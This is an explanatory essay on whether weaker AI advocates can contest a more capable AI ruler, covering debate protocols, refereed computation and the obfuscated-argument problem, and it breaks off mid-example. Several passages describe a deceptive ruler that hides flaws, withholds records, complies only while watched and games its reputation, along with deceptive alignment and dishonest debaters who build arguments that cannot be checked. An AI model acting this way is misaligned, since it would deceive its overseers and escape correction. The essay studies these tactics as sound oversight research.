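# Whether weaker AI advocates can effectively contest a more capable AI ruler

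## The contest between a weaker advocate and an AI ruler

An AI ruler is an AI system that makes and carries out decisions for a society with little or no human approval of each one. No such ruler exists. An AI advocate is a less capable system that argues against the ruler's decisions on behalf of a person or group. The judge who decides between them may be a person, a panel, another AI system or the ruler itself. This arrangement combines two proposals that already have defenders: giving important decisions to the most capable system available, and giving each person an AI system that speaks for them. Their compatibility depends on whether the weaker system can win when it has the better case.

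An AI ruler is a "sovereign" with authority over people. The term "sovereign" comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more capable than people, which sorts such machines into "castes". An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out one high-level command and waits for the next. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range, according to EA Forum's *Sovereign AI*, which takes its definition from the book. Bostrom held that each caste could more or less imitate the others, according to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. The same summary notes that even an AI that worked in an office and made its own decisions would be a sovereign.

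The idea of an AI advocate comes from several recent sources. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, imagines a personal advocate for everyone, a "fiduciary extension of yourself" that learns its client's preferences and negotiates on the client's behalf. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andy Hall proposes a tireless delegate that would watch council meetings, file comments and claim benefits. *HABERMOLT* (2026) delegates deliberation to AI representatives, on the ground that direct participation breaks down as groups grow. Krier meant his advocates as an alternative to a central planner, and he calls the idea of one all-knowing AI a fallacy. Under an AI ruler, the same advocates would have to contest orders instead of striking bargains. Kulveit (2025) objects in *Individual AI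 representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that such advocates may struggle even as bargainers, since companies and states will have stronger ones.

### Handing decisions over, and keeping dissent

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes handing power to AIs, expecting them to surpass people in virtue, intellect and speed. The post argues that designers can aim for virtue, which evolution did not, and that some future threats may move faster than any human committee. Before the handover, there should be strong evidence that the systems have no hidden motives, and they should have a record of good decisions at low stakes, such as running a company. They should also stay willing to revise their values, and ideally people would keep a legal route to taking power back. But Bentham's Bulldog sees little use in a lasting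 human veto, arguing that Magnus Carlsen would play worse chess if a beginner could overrule his moves.

The chess argument is strong against a judge who overrules the ruler on a hunch, but much weaker against an advocate. If a beginner points out that a move loses the queen, Carlsen can check this in seconds, and he gains by listening if the beginner is right. Chess also has a fixed aim that both players know, while a government's decisions depend partly on what the governed want, which the governed know something about.

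Other objections to AI rule don't depend on who is more intelligent. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) collects several from political philosophy. David Estlund argues that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to command, and he calls the move from "expert" to "boss" a fallacy. For Philip Pettit, freedom means that nobody has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in one's life, even if they never use it. By that standard, even a perfectly kind ruler dominates people who have no effective way to contest its decisions. Rost adds that such theories tacitly assume the governors and the governed have roughly comparable minds, because people must be able to tell that an interference is arbitrary before they can contest it. An AI advocate might restore some of that parity on behalf of the governed. Ramez Naam, in *two ai futures to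 choose from*, bases his worry on what happened in the last century when too much power was concentrated in one place.

### Four steps and a town's water

Suppose a ruler decides to close the riverside wells that serve a town of 40,000 people and pipe in water from a reservoir in the hills. Meter records cover 34,000 people, who each use 150 litres on an average day and 225 on the hottest days. Their peak use is 7.65 million litres a day, and the ruler sizes the pipeline to carry 8.5 million. But the other 6,000 people pump from private wells without meters, and the plan closes those wells too. At the same rate of use, they add 1.35 million litres on the hottest days. The true peak is therefore 9 million litres, so the taps run short in the hottest week of the summer.

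The advocate must first find the flaw. It represents a household on the east side of town that has its own pump, so it asks whether the demand figure includes such houses.

The advocate must then demonstrate the flaw, not just report that the figure looks low. A list of addresses without meters, some electricity bills for the pumps and a few lines of arithmetic would be enough, because a judge can check each of them.

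The advocate must also convince the judge. The ruler may answer with several hundred pages of modelling in which east-side households use less water once they have to pay for it. That prediction may be right, but a judge who cannot follow the model must still decide whether it answers the objection or only obscures it, and will be somewhat inclined to side with the ruler because it is usually right.

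Last, the contest succeeds only if the decision changes, so that the town gets a larger pipe or keeps its wells. By the time the judge rules, the ruler may have signed the contracts and sealed the wells. It may exempt only the household that complained, or reissue the same plan with a new justification. Being right does not guarantee a change. A commenter quoted in *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* points to climate policy, where broad scientific agreement has not brought action on the scale of the problem.

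The chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(locate) × P(demonstrate, once located) × P(convince, once demonstrated) × P(change, once convinced)

With an 80% chance of success at each of the four steps, the advocate wins about 41% of the contests it ought to win. If the chance at any one step is near zero, the overall chance is too, however good the other steps are. An experiment in which AI critics find many errors is therefore evidence about the locating step but not about the other three. A procedure also has to reject bad objections, or any eloquent complaint could keep the town from having a pipeline.

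### What "less capable" can mean

A capability gap is how much stronger one party is than another, and there are at least four kinds. A computation gap lets the stronger party examine more possibilities, such as a million pipeline routes instead of a hundred. A skill gap lets it do better work with the same amount of computing. An information gap is a difference in what the parties know, including what the ruler knows about its own reasons. A persuasion gap is a difference in how well they can convince a judge, whether or not they are right.

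These gaps can favor different sides. The water advocate is behind on computation, skill and persuasion, but ahead on the one piece of information that mattered. Too little computation or skill mostly makes it harder to find a flaw, while missing information makes it harder both to find the flaw and to demonstrate it. Persuasion matters most before the judge, and the right choice of judge can remove that gap, since flattery has no effect on a formal proof checker, as *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) observes. But someone must first state the dispute in formal terms, which is hard for a question like "will the east side use less water?" Whether the decision gets changed depends more on who controls the valves than on any of these gaps.

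### What may favour the weaker side

The main hope for a weaker advocate is verification asymmetry, which a task has when checking an answer, or showing that it is wrong, takes much less work than producing one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives the example of Sudoku, where filling the grid takes a long search but checking a full grid only means looking for repeats. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search. Anyone who can check answers can also produce one by proposing candidates until one passes, so the extra work in producing an answer is the search. Whether a shortcut around the search always exists is the P versus NP question, which is still unsolved.

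An advocate therefore needs to find only one false claim in the ruler's design for the water system, not design a better system. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a paper from the developers of a multi-agent research system, describes the same division of labour. The system's checking agents attack one stated claim at a time instead of redoing the whole task, because a second full attempt can introduce a second chain of errors. According to the paper, the asymmetry lies "in the task, not necessarily in model size". This is a developer's rationale for its own product, but the reasoning also applies to a small advocate facing a large ruler.

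The advantage of checking over producing applies only to some flaws. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on AI in university mathematics, separates bounded checks, which take less work than producing the answer, from unbounded ones, where the checker needs the full competence of whoever did the work. Counting the people without meters is a bounded check, while judging whether the reservoir will refill through thirty years of changing rainfall is unbounded. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives historical cases in which people could make a thing well before they could check it, such as thalidomide, which chemists synthesised before biologists could verify its long-term effects. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that where no exact check exists, judging quality raises the average without guaranteeing a correct answer. For AI models the advantage can even reverse, and *The Future of Facts* (2026)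 cites work by West and colleagues on tasks where models seem to generate better than they verify. A ruler that wanted to protect a plan from challenge would have good reason to rest it on claims that nobody can check easily.

The second advantage is knowledge of the client. Krier borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners lack the knowledge of time and place that people on the spot have. More computation does not supply that knowledge, although a meter on every private pump would. The client's wishes are harder to measure, and an advocate that has talked with its client for years may know them well. Hall gives reasons to doubt this advantage. AI agents' stated preferences drift as they work. In his experiment on shareholder votes, an AI system matched professional advisers' recommendations quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording flipped its answer.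 A ruler that writes its own proposals could choose wording that produces the answer it wants. Hall also asks what happens when a person tells an agent to complain about the company that runs it. This problem would be worse if the ruler ran the data centres on which every advocate depended.

Adding more advocates also helps, up to a point. If each advocate has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the flaw, at least one of sixty independent advocates will find it about 95% of the time. But sixty copies of one model are not independent, and may all miss the same thing. More advocates also raise more mistaken objections. If each has a 1 in 20 chance of raising a plausible but mistaken objection to a sound plan, sixty independent advocates will raise at least one against about 95% of sound plans. The judge then has to tell the real flaws from the mistaken objections.

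The advocate's task is easier if the ruler bears the burden of proof. The ruler must then show that 8.5 million litres is enough, and the advocate wins by showing that the ruler has not done so, without having to prove the true figure. This matters most for unbounded questions, where neither side can prove much. The drawback is delay, even to good plans, which people who want AI rule for its speed hope to avoid.

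### Rulers that want correction, do not care, or deceive

In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2026) describes the best sort of ruler. It would resemble a professor of Kant who could easily out-argue a student but still accepts that the student may be right on some point. It would test its plans in small steps and seek other people's approval before going further. The closest property in the AI safety literature is corrigibility, which Rost, following Soares and colleagues, describes as cooperating with correction and shutdown despite incentives to resist.

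Under such a ruler, the hard step is finding the flaw. Bostrom's sovereign might offer a preview of what it will do, but *Superintelligence 15* explains why that may not be enough. A preview of a large plan leaves out nearly everything, so the AI has to choose which details to show. If it is mistaken about what people value and does not know how, it will leave out the details that would have alarmed them. A willing ruler would show the town the pipeline's route and costs but would not mention the private pumps, because it would not know that they mattered. The persuasion gap also remains when the ruler is honest, because it can argue very well for a mistake it sincerely believes.

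An indifferent ruler doesn't lie, but it doesn't help the advocate either. It publishes what the rules require in whatever form is easiest to produce, so the advocate has to work out the demand figure from the pipe's diameter. The lack of information makes a flaw harder to find and harder to demonstrate. If this ruler loses, it does what the judgment literally requires and changes nothing else, so the final step needs a judge who writes precise orders and checks that the ruler has followed them.

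A deceptive ruler can interfere with every step of a challenge. It can place a flaw where it is hard to check, withhold the records that would prove it, tell the judge what the judge is inclined to believe, and then comply only while someone is watching. Rost cites work by Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its designers' aims during evaluation but pursues others once in use. The advocate may not know whether the ruler is deceptive. A deceptive ruler could concede a hundred small appeals, including those about water pipes, and gain a reputation for welcoming correction.

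### When the ruler judges its own case

If the ruler is also the judge, convincing the judge is nearly the same as changing the decision, because the ruler can act on any objection it accepts. This arrangement is attractive when the ruler wants correction, because it can follow a highly technical demonstration better than any human panel could, and the advocate need not worry that the other side will out-argue the judge. If the ruler is indifferent, the appeal depends on whether the ruler has any reason to put effort into considering it. A deceiving ruler already knows about the flaw, so it learns from the hearing only which advocates have noticed.

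Even a ruler willing to hear appeals may judge them poorly, because the assumption that produced its plan may also shape its verdict. *Apodex 1.1* reports that, in a much smaller setting, its reviewers work in contexts separate from the main agent's, since a checker that inherits the whole line of thought is easily anchored by the same assumptions. A ruler could likewise send appeals to a fresh copy of itself that had never seen the reasoning behind the plan. The copy may catch a slip in that reasoning, but it will not catch a blind spot that comes from training, because every copy shares it.

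Pettit's objection holds however good the verdicts are, because a town that can appeal only to the ruler depends on the ruler's goodwill. Rost's framework therefore gives identifiable human institutions the authority to override or dissolve the arrangement, and requires that they be able to use it with the capabilities they have. For the town, this could simply be a council with the legal and physical power to keep the old wells open until someone has counted the pumps.

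## How a limited honest party can beat an unlimited liar in debate theory

A council that cannot repeat a ruler's calculations can still check them, as long as somebody else can repeat them. Computer scientists call this problem refereed computation. A weak referee questions two stronger parties who make opposite claims about the same computation, and at least one of them is honest. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz with the model, and Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian with working out in 1997 exactly which problems such a referee can settle. These include problems far harder than any the referee could solve alone. But Feige and Kilian gave both parties unlimited computing power, so their result doesn't show what an advocate could do with less.

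Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) described a method that requires much less of the honest party in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*. A customer with a weak computer sends the same job to several cloud servers and can identify the correct answer if at least one server is honest, without knowing in advance which one. The method works for any job that an ordinary computer can do efficiently. They built a prototype called Quin for Windows programs and ran it on live cloud servers.

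### Halving a dispute of a million steps

*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes how a referee can settle a dispute between two such parties by using binary search to find the point where they first disagree. Suppose a ruler calculates a region's water demand with a program that takes 1,048,576 (2^20) steps, and an advocate runs the same program on the same data but gets a different result. The referee doesn't have time to run a million steps but can run one.

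Both sides agree on the contents of the program's memory before the first step. The judge asks the ruler for the contents after step 524,288, halfway through, and the advocate compares the answer with its own record. If the two match, the disagreement must arise in the second half, and otherwise it arises in the first. The judge then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. If the ruler falsified step 700,000, the search goes like this:

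| Round | Ruler states the memory after step | Advocate's record | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | same | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | different | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | same | 131,072 |
| 4 | 720,896 | different | 65,536 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 20 | 699,999 | same | 1 |

The two sides now agree on the memory's contents after step 699,999 but not after step 700,000. The judge carries out step 700,000, gets the advocate's result, and rules against the ruler.

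Extra computing power does not help the ruler here. In every round, the disputed stretch starts from correct memory contents and ends with incorrect ones. If the ruler gives correct contents for the midpoint, the second half leads from a correct state to an incorrect one, and if it gives incorrect contents, the first half does. After twenty rounds, the ruler has to defend a single step from a correct state to an incorrect one, and no such step follows the program. A faster ruler can consider more false midpoints, but the advocate only has to compare each midpoint the ruler gives with its own record.

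The advocate has to run the whole program, which takes about 17 minutes at a thousandth of a second per step. A ruler a million times faster finishes in about a thousandth of a second, but its speed doesn't affect who wins as long as the judge allows the advocate those 17 minutes.

The same search protects a sound plan. If the advocate is lying or mistaken, the search ends at a step that the ruler carried out correctly, and the objection fails. Even when many advocates object at once, the judge needs to ask only twenty short questions and check one step to reject each bad objection.

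A computer's memory may be too large to read out twenty times, so practical versions exchange hashes, which are short fingerprints of the contents. Two different states can have the same hash, and a liar who found such a pair could pass one state off as the other. Canetti and colleagues use hashes for which finding such a pair is infeasible on realistic computers, so their general guarantee does not cover an unlimited liar. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the later journal article on the same work, adds a one-round protocol that does not depend on limits to the liar's computing power, but it only works for computations that many processors can share and finish quickly.

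### The 2018 debate theorem

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) applied the idea to debates between AI systems. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. According to the paper, only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

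Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters think will decide the choice, rather than every reason for and against each place.

To see how far this could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a simple program. Suppose that the program H reads a question q and whatever the debaters have written, and that its running time grows only moderately with the length of the question (as the square or the cube, say, which mathematicians call polynomial growth). On its own, H can answer only easy questions. If one system may show it a statement x, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to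 check. With an opponent who may reply with y, the first system wins if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

or in words, if there is some statement x that H accepts whatever the opponent replies. Each further exchange adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. When the number of exchanges can grow polynomially too, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in the class PSPACE.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Even a memory of 100 on-off switches has 2^100 possible settings, and a machine that went through a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish. Perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns is in PSPACE, and so is counting the primes below a very large number. In a debate about the primes, one side states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range.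 If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent picks a half with a false count. They repeat this with the chosen half until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime.

An honest opponent must know which half is false, and for a large enough range this means counting more primes than any real machine could. The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so its guarantee does not cover a weaker advocate. Suppose a ruler runs a simulation of 2^100 steps, falsifies one step at random, and carries out the rest correctly. An advocate that can run only 2^39 steps, about 550 billion, cannot check the ruler's midpoints until the disputed stretch is short enough, so it has to guess in the first 60 rounds. Its chance of guessing right in all 60 is about one in a billion billion.

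Irving and colleagues describe the results from complexity theory as analogies and their judge as limited but free of error. They warn that if one debater is too strong, it may be able to tell lies the other cannot refute. They planned to avoid this problem by having a system debate a copy of itself, but people under an AI ruler could do that only if the ruler let them use a copy of it.

### Doubly-efficient debate

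*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) provides the strongest theoretical result in the weaker advocate's favour. It limits the honest debater to a polynomial number of steps and the judge to far fewer, but puts no limit on the liar. "Doubly efficient" refers to the limits on the honest debater and the judge.

The definition has two parts. Completeness requires that an honest debater defending a true claim wins with probability above one half against any opponent strategy, however much computing power it uses. Soundness requires that an honest debater attacking a false claim keeps the liar's chance of winning below one half, again with no limit on the liar's strategy or computing power. An advocate with a good objection relies on soundness, while the ruler relies on completeness to protect good plans from bad objections.

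In the simplest protocol, the debaters halve the dispute as in the water example, but the judge reads the full memory contents instead of fingerprints, so an unlimited liar has no fingerprints to forge. The second protocol takes less of the judge's time. One debater writes out every step of the computation, the other names a step it claims is wrong, and the judge reads only the entries that step depends on. This version uses cross-examination, in which the parties can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. The judge can also look up any part of the record without reading the rest. The practical equivalent would be for a ruler to publish its whole calculation, with no way to alter it afterwards, before it knows which step the advocate will attack.

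In the bounds below, T is the number of steps in the honest computation, S is the memory it uses, l is the length of one question to a human, and K measures how sensitive the result is to small shifts in human opinion. The bounds omit constant factors.

| Protocol | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Questions to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | a fixed number |
| Cross-examination | T log T | l log T | a fixed number |
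| Cross-examination with noisy human answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The table has no column for the liar because the liar's work is unlimited in all three protocols. In the first two, the honest side always wins and does little more work than the computation itself takes.

A ruler's plan, however, is more likely to come from a long search than from a fixed program. The 2023 paper also covers this case, in which one debater proposes a solution with a written argument for it. The honest side receives both, so it never has to find the solution itself. This requires an argument that a person with enough time could verify in full.

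Of the debate results so far, this one comes closest to an advocate facing a ruler, because the honest party can have less computing power than the liar. A gap in persuasiveness matters less than usual because the judge checks one step instead of weighing speeches, although the judge still has to get that step right. The theorem covers finding the flaw, demonstrating it and convincing the judge, but not whether anyone then changes the plan.

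Computations that involve chance are harder, because a liar simulating random events can choose outcomes that are each plausible but together very unlikely. Irving and colleagues left this problem open in 2018. In the 2023 protocol, the two sides choose the random numbers jointly. If the ruler says an event has a 75% chance, each side picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole-number part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. The event happens because 0.33 is below 0.75. As long as one side picks at random, the other cannot steer the result.

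The advocate can also dispute a claimed probability. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning, in which one debater says there is a 75% chance that a human would find a certain study clearly flawed. If the other debater objects, human raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if the share who find it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

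This protocol needs many more human answers, and it guarantees the honest side a win only 60% of the time, though repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that. If K is 1, meaning that a one-point shift in human opinion moves the result by at most one point, the constants in the published protocol come to about 20 million human answers about a single disputed step. A tighter proof would need fewer, but a "constant" number of questions only means that the number doesn't grow with the length of the plan, and it may still be far too large for a council. K can also be as large as the number of steps, in which case the protocol no longer reduces the number of human answers needed.

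### Whether the judge needs an advocate at all

When a question depends on human judgement, a judge may not be able to check the ruler efficiently by questioning it alone. Theorems in computer science show how a weak verifier can check a single untrusted party, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these hold for precisely defined mathematical tasks and fail when the computation has to consult human judgement as a black box. Adding an opponent makes efficient checking possible again.

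In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show that some such computations need no opponent. Their main case is a robust computation, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers is wrong. If the result would stay the same with 1% of the answers wrong, the judge can check a sample whose size is some multiple of a hundred, however many answers the computation used. For results that depend on every answer, they cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such shortcut exists. An advocate is therefore most useful where one wrong judgement can overturn a plan.

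Chen and colleagues distrust debate because they think it needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. The 2018 theorem can fairly be read as requiring equal ability, but the 2023 theorem puts no limit on the liar's power. Both theorems do require a truthful party, so the ruler's false claim will stand if no advocate is honest and competent enough to identify the false step.

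### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort by "debate query complexity". This is the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no symbols) the judge must look at to reach the right verdict, whatever the dishonest side does.

A computation can be represented as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of that gate, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. With 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads at most 23 bits, 20 of which identify the disputed gate.

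Their main theorem applies the same method to the judge's own reasoning. One debater writes out how the verdict follows from the debate, and the other names a step that fails, so the judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. Debate can therefore settle every problem in PSPACE, even with some fixed advice added for each length of question, while the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. No method can do much better when the answer depends on every bit of the question, even if the judge picks at random what to read.

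The paper's conclusion gives a figure of around 20 queries for a question a million bits long, however hard the problem is. This is close to the theoretical minimum, but harder problems can take somewhat more. If checking the debate in full needs a circuit of a trillion gates, the bound is still only 43 bits. If a person takes ten minutes to check one step, checking all 1,048,576 steps of a plan would take about 84 years of full-time work, while settling a dispute that comes down to one step takes little more than ten minutes.

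These savings apply only to the judge, because the 2026 paper again assumes all-powerful debaters and leaves the case of limited debaters open. In the circuit protocol, though, the honest side only has to evaluate the circuit, so an advocate that can do this doesn't need unlimited power. The debaters still have to write out and store the full record, no matter how little of it the judge reads.

### Which government decisions fit

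A benefits budget comes close to meeting the conditions. Suppose published rules set a housing payment for each of 1,048,576 households, and the ruler announces the total. The advocate recalculates it and gets a different figure. The ruler states subtotals for the two halves of the list, and the advocate says which one is wrong. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after twenty rounds they disagree about one household. A clerk can work out that household's payment from the rules. Irving and colleagues say this kind of challenge works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, but doubt that it works in general.

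The advocate needs every household's records to do this, which raises a privacy problem that the theorems don't cover. The theorems assume that both debaters have the same data, so they reveal little about debates where one has data the other lacks. In the town with private wells, a ruler that started from the meter records could do every step correctly and still get 8.5 million litres a day. The halving search would then find no wrong step, and the judge would uphold the plan. The judge can catch the flaw only if the ruler has to state, as a step in its argument, that the metered households are the whole town. The advocate can then dispute that step with its list of addresses. Irving and colleagues make a similar point about a coin flip, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin is never shown.

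The argument must also break down into steps that a person can judge. If the ruler's figure comes from a neural network, an advocate with a copy of the network could use the halving search to prove that the ruler misreported its output. But each step would be a multiplication or an addition, and checking those shows only what the network computed, not whether its answer is correct for the town. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede in their 2023 paper that very powerful systems may carry out computations that have no human-checkable record of reasonable length. If the ruler gives only an outline instead, it may hide the false step where an honest opponent would need exponential time to find it. This is called the "obfuscated argument problem".

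The judge must then be right about the one step that reaches them. The noisy version of the theorem allows for people who disagree with each other, but not for a mistake that nearly everyone makes. If a judge wrongly accepts one false step in every 10,000, an argument of 1,048,576 steps has about 105 places where a lie would survive a correct objection, and the ruler's computing power becomes useful again for searching for them. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can tolerate a judge who is always wrong about certain questions. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and a weaker advocate may find this harder than the arithmetic.

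Drafting a law is an intermediate case, and Brown-Cohen and his co-authors use it to motivate their work. They mention governments and companies that lost millions through a misplaced comma, and an article they cite puts one US government loss at $38.4 million. An advocate could point to the comma, and a lawyer could judge that sentence without reading the rest. But a law can also fail because two clauses, hundreds of pages apart and each reasonable on its own, have a bad effect together. The lawyer can judge this only if the written argument includes a step that compares them.

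Forecasts of social effects mostly fail to meet the conditions. Suppose a ruler predicts that closing small village schools will improve exam results without driving young families away. It may have relied on hundreds of weak pieces of evidence, with no agreed rule for combining them. It could set out its reasoning as a review of earlier closures, as in the caffeine example, and an advocate could then show that it had left out or misreported a study. That would settle whether the ruler followed its stated method, but not whether these villages will behave like the earlier ones. The protocol for noisy answers doesn't help either, because it checks a disputed probability by sampling the same step many times, for example by putting one question to a thousand raters. A council can't repeatedly close the same schools to count how often families leave.

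## Arguments whose errors neither side can locate

Repeatedly halving a dispute to find an error works only if the advocate can tell, at every split, which half contains it. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between human volunteers and contractors while working at OpenAI. They found that expert debaters often could not tell which half contained the error, even when they knew the other side's conclusion was false.

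### Debates about physics puzzles

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the first round of this work, from the second half of 2019. Two people who understood physics debated a puzzle in front of a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong answer with any argument that might convince the judge. The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics* and required careful thought but little mathematics. The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. The two debaters were about equally skilled, and the judge was weaker than both.

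Judges recruited online were often inattentive. The team later accepted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, which gave them careful judges who still found the puzzles hard.

One puzzle is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the melted ice fills the space the cube took up below the surface.

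At first, dishonest debaters did well by pretending not to understand awkward questions or changing the subject. Even clever judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably pick the honest side. The team then made each round focus on one disputed claim, but ambiguous words caused problems. Barnes told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that in a puzzle about icebergs, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the bubble in one part of the argument and only the ice in another. Cross-examination helped because the questions go to a copy of the AI debater saved earlier in the debate, which doesn't know which meaning would help later. People can't be copied, so the team put such questions to a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

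The team also let debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to examine next. An honest debater who knows where the error is wins the points back by exposing it, while a dishonest debater who repeatedly uses the rule to attack a sound argument keeps losing points. But the rule doesn't help an honest debater who can't locate the error.

### One false claim in a thousand

Dishonest debaters could still win under these rules. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe "obfuscated arguments", which are long arguments for a wrong answer that contain a few false steps neither debater can identify. They give examples for puzzles about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of each argument, it was unclear which side contained the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it without checking every claim.

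To build such an argument for a wrong answer, the debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if that answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. The debater asserts this claim, then supports it in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has so many plausible assumptions, some of them false, that the wrong answer is easy to defend. The debater doesn't need to know which assumptions are false.

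In a simplified example, a 999-tonne iceberg floats in a freshwater lake and displaces 999 cubic metres of water. The dishonest debater says the lake will fall when the ice melts, and lists 1,000 one-cubic-metre blocks of space that the iceberg supposedly fills below the surface. If the list were correct, the meltwater would be one cubic metre too little to fill that space. But one of the blocks is open water, and only a diver could tell which. The honest debater knows from the iceberg's weight that the list is one block too long, but can't identify the false entry.

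If one of the list's 1,000 entries is false, a diver whom the judge sends to 20 blocks chosen at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Suppose the judge initially thinks the list is equally likely to be correct or to contain one false entry. After 20 checks that find no error, the judge's confidence in the list should rise from 50% to only about 50.5%. A 95% chance of finding the error would require 950 checks.

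### Why "one of these steps is wrong" fails

The honest debater can truthfully say that one of the 1,000 entries must be wrong, but a liar can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two primes that nobody is known to have found. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors other than itself, and offers a quick mathematical test with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it has no such factor below some number X and none above X. One of these two claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could find the factors. So the honest debater can only say that there is an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater then says the same about the proof of the test.

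A judge might see through this trick, because a proof about a simple test should be much easier to check than a search for enormous factors. Barnes and Christiano accept this, but they found no such clue in the physics debates, where honest arguments also became long. In one honest argument about icebergs, they had written more than 20 claims and finished only one branch. In their partly written honest arguments, the two sides' probabilities for a basic claim were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know physics.

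The honest debater could also argue that the opponent would have found an error if there were one, which works if the judge believes it. But an expert may trust one argument and distrust another because experience solving many problems makes one approach feel clean and the other messy. Barnes points out that this feeling is hard to justify to a layperson step by step.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges should trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors, or robust enough that it would take many errors to overturn it. Doubly-efficient debate takes the first option by requiring a debater to write out the full argument.

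The evidence is informal. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can produce such arguments at will. They had built several and judged them by eye, without systematically testing whether other experts could find the flaws. She later added that the honest debaters may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Still, the debates suggest that a weaker advocate could struggle, since the honest side got stuck against an opponent of equal skill. A more skilled ruler might also know where the error is and could steer every exchange away from it.

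### Prover-estimator debate

In May 2025, *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things researchers would need before relying on debate to train very capable systems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), first released in June 2025 and revised in July 2026, offers a partial solution. It lets the honest side say "one of these is wrong, but I don't know which", as long as that side puts numbers on its doubts.

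One system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. If the ruler is the prover and the advocate is the estimator, a debate about a new water supply goes like this:

1. The ruler says that the supply will be enough. The advocate says how likely it thinks this is, and the ruler earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more the advocate agrees.
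2. The ruler says whether the advocate's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits its claim into a few smaller claims.
3. The advocate assigns probabilities to the smaller claims, including the chance of each combination of true and false.
4. The judge works out what these new figures imply for the original claim. If they differ from the advocate's earlier figure in the direction the ruler named, the ruler gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, it loses.
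5. The ruler picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with higher stakes.
6. At the last level, a person decides whether the claim is true. The ruler gains or loses according to how far the advocate's figure was from that verdict, and in which direction.

The advocate loses whatever the ruler gains. Suppose the advocate gives the supply a 70% chance of being enough, and the ruler says this is too low. If the advocate's figures for the smaller claims imply 90%, the ruler gains 0.2 times the stake for that round. If they imply 60%, the ruler loses 0.1 times the stake.

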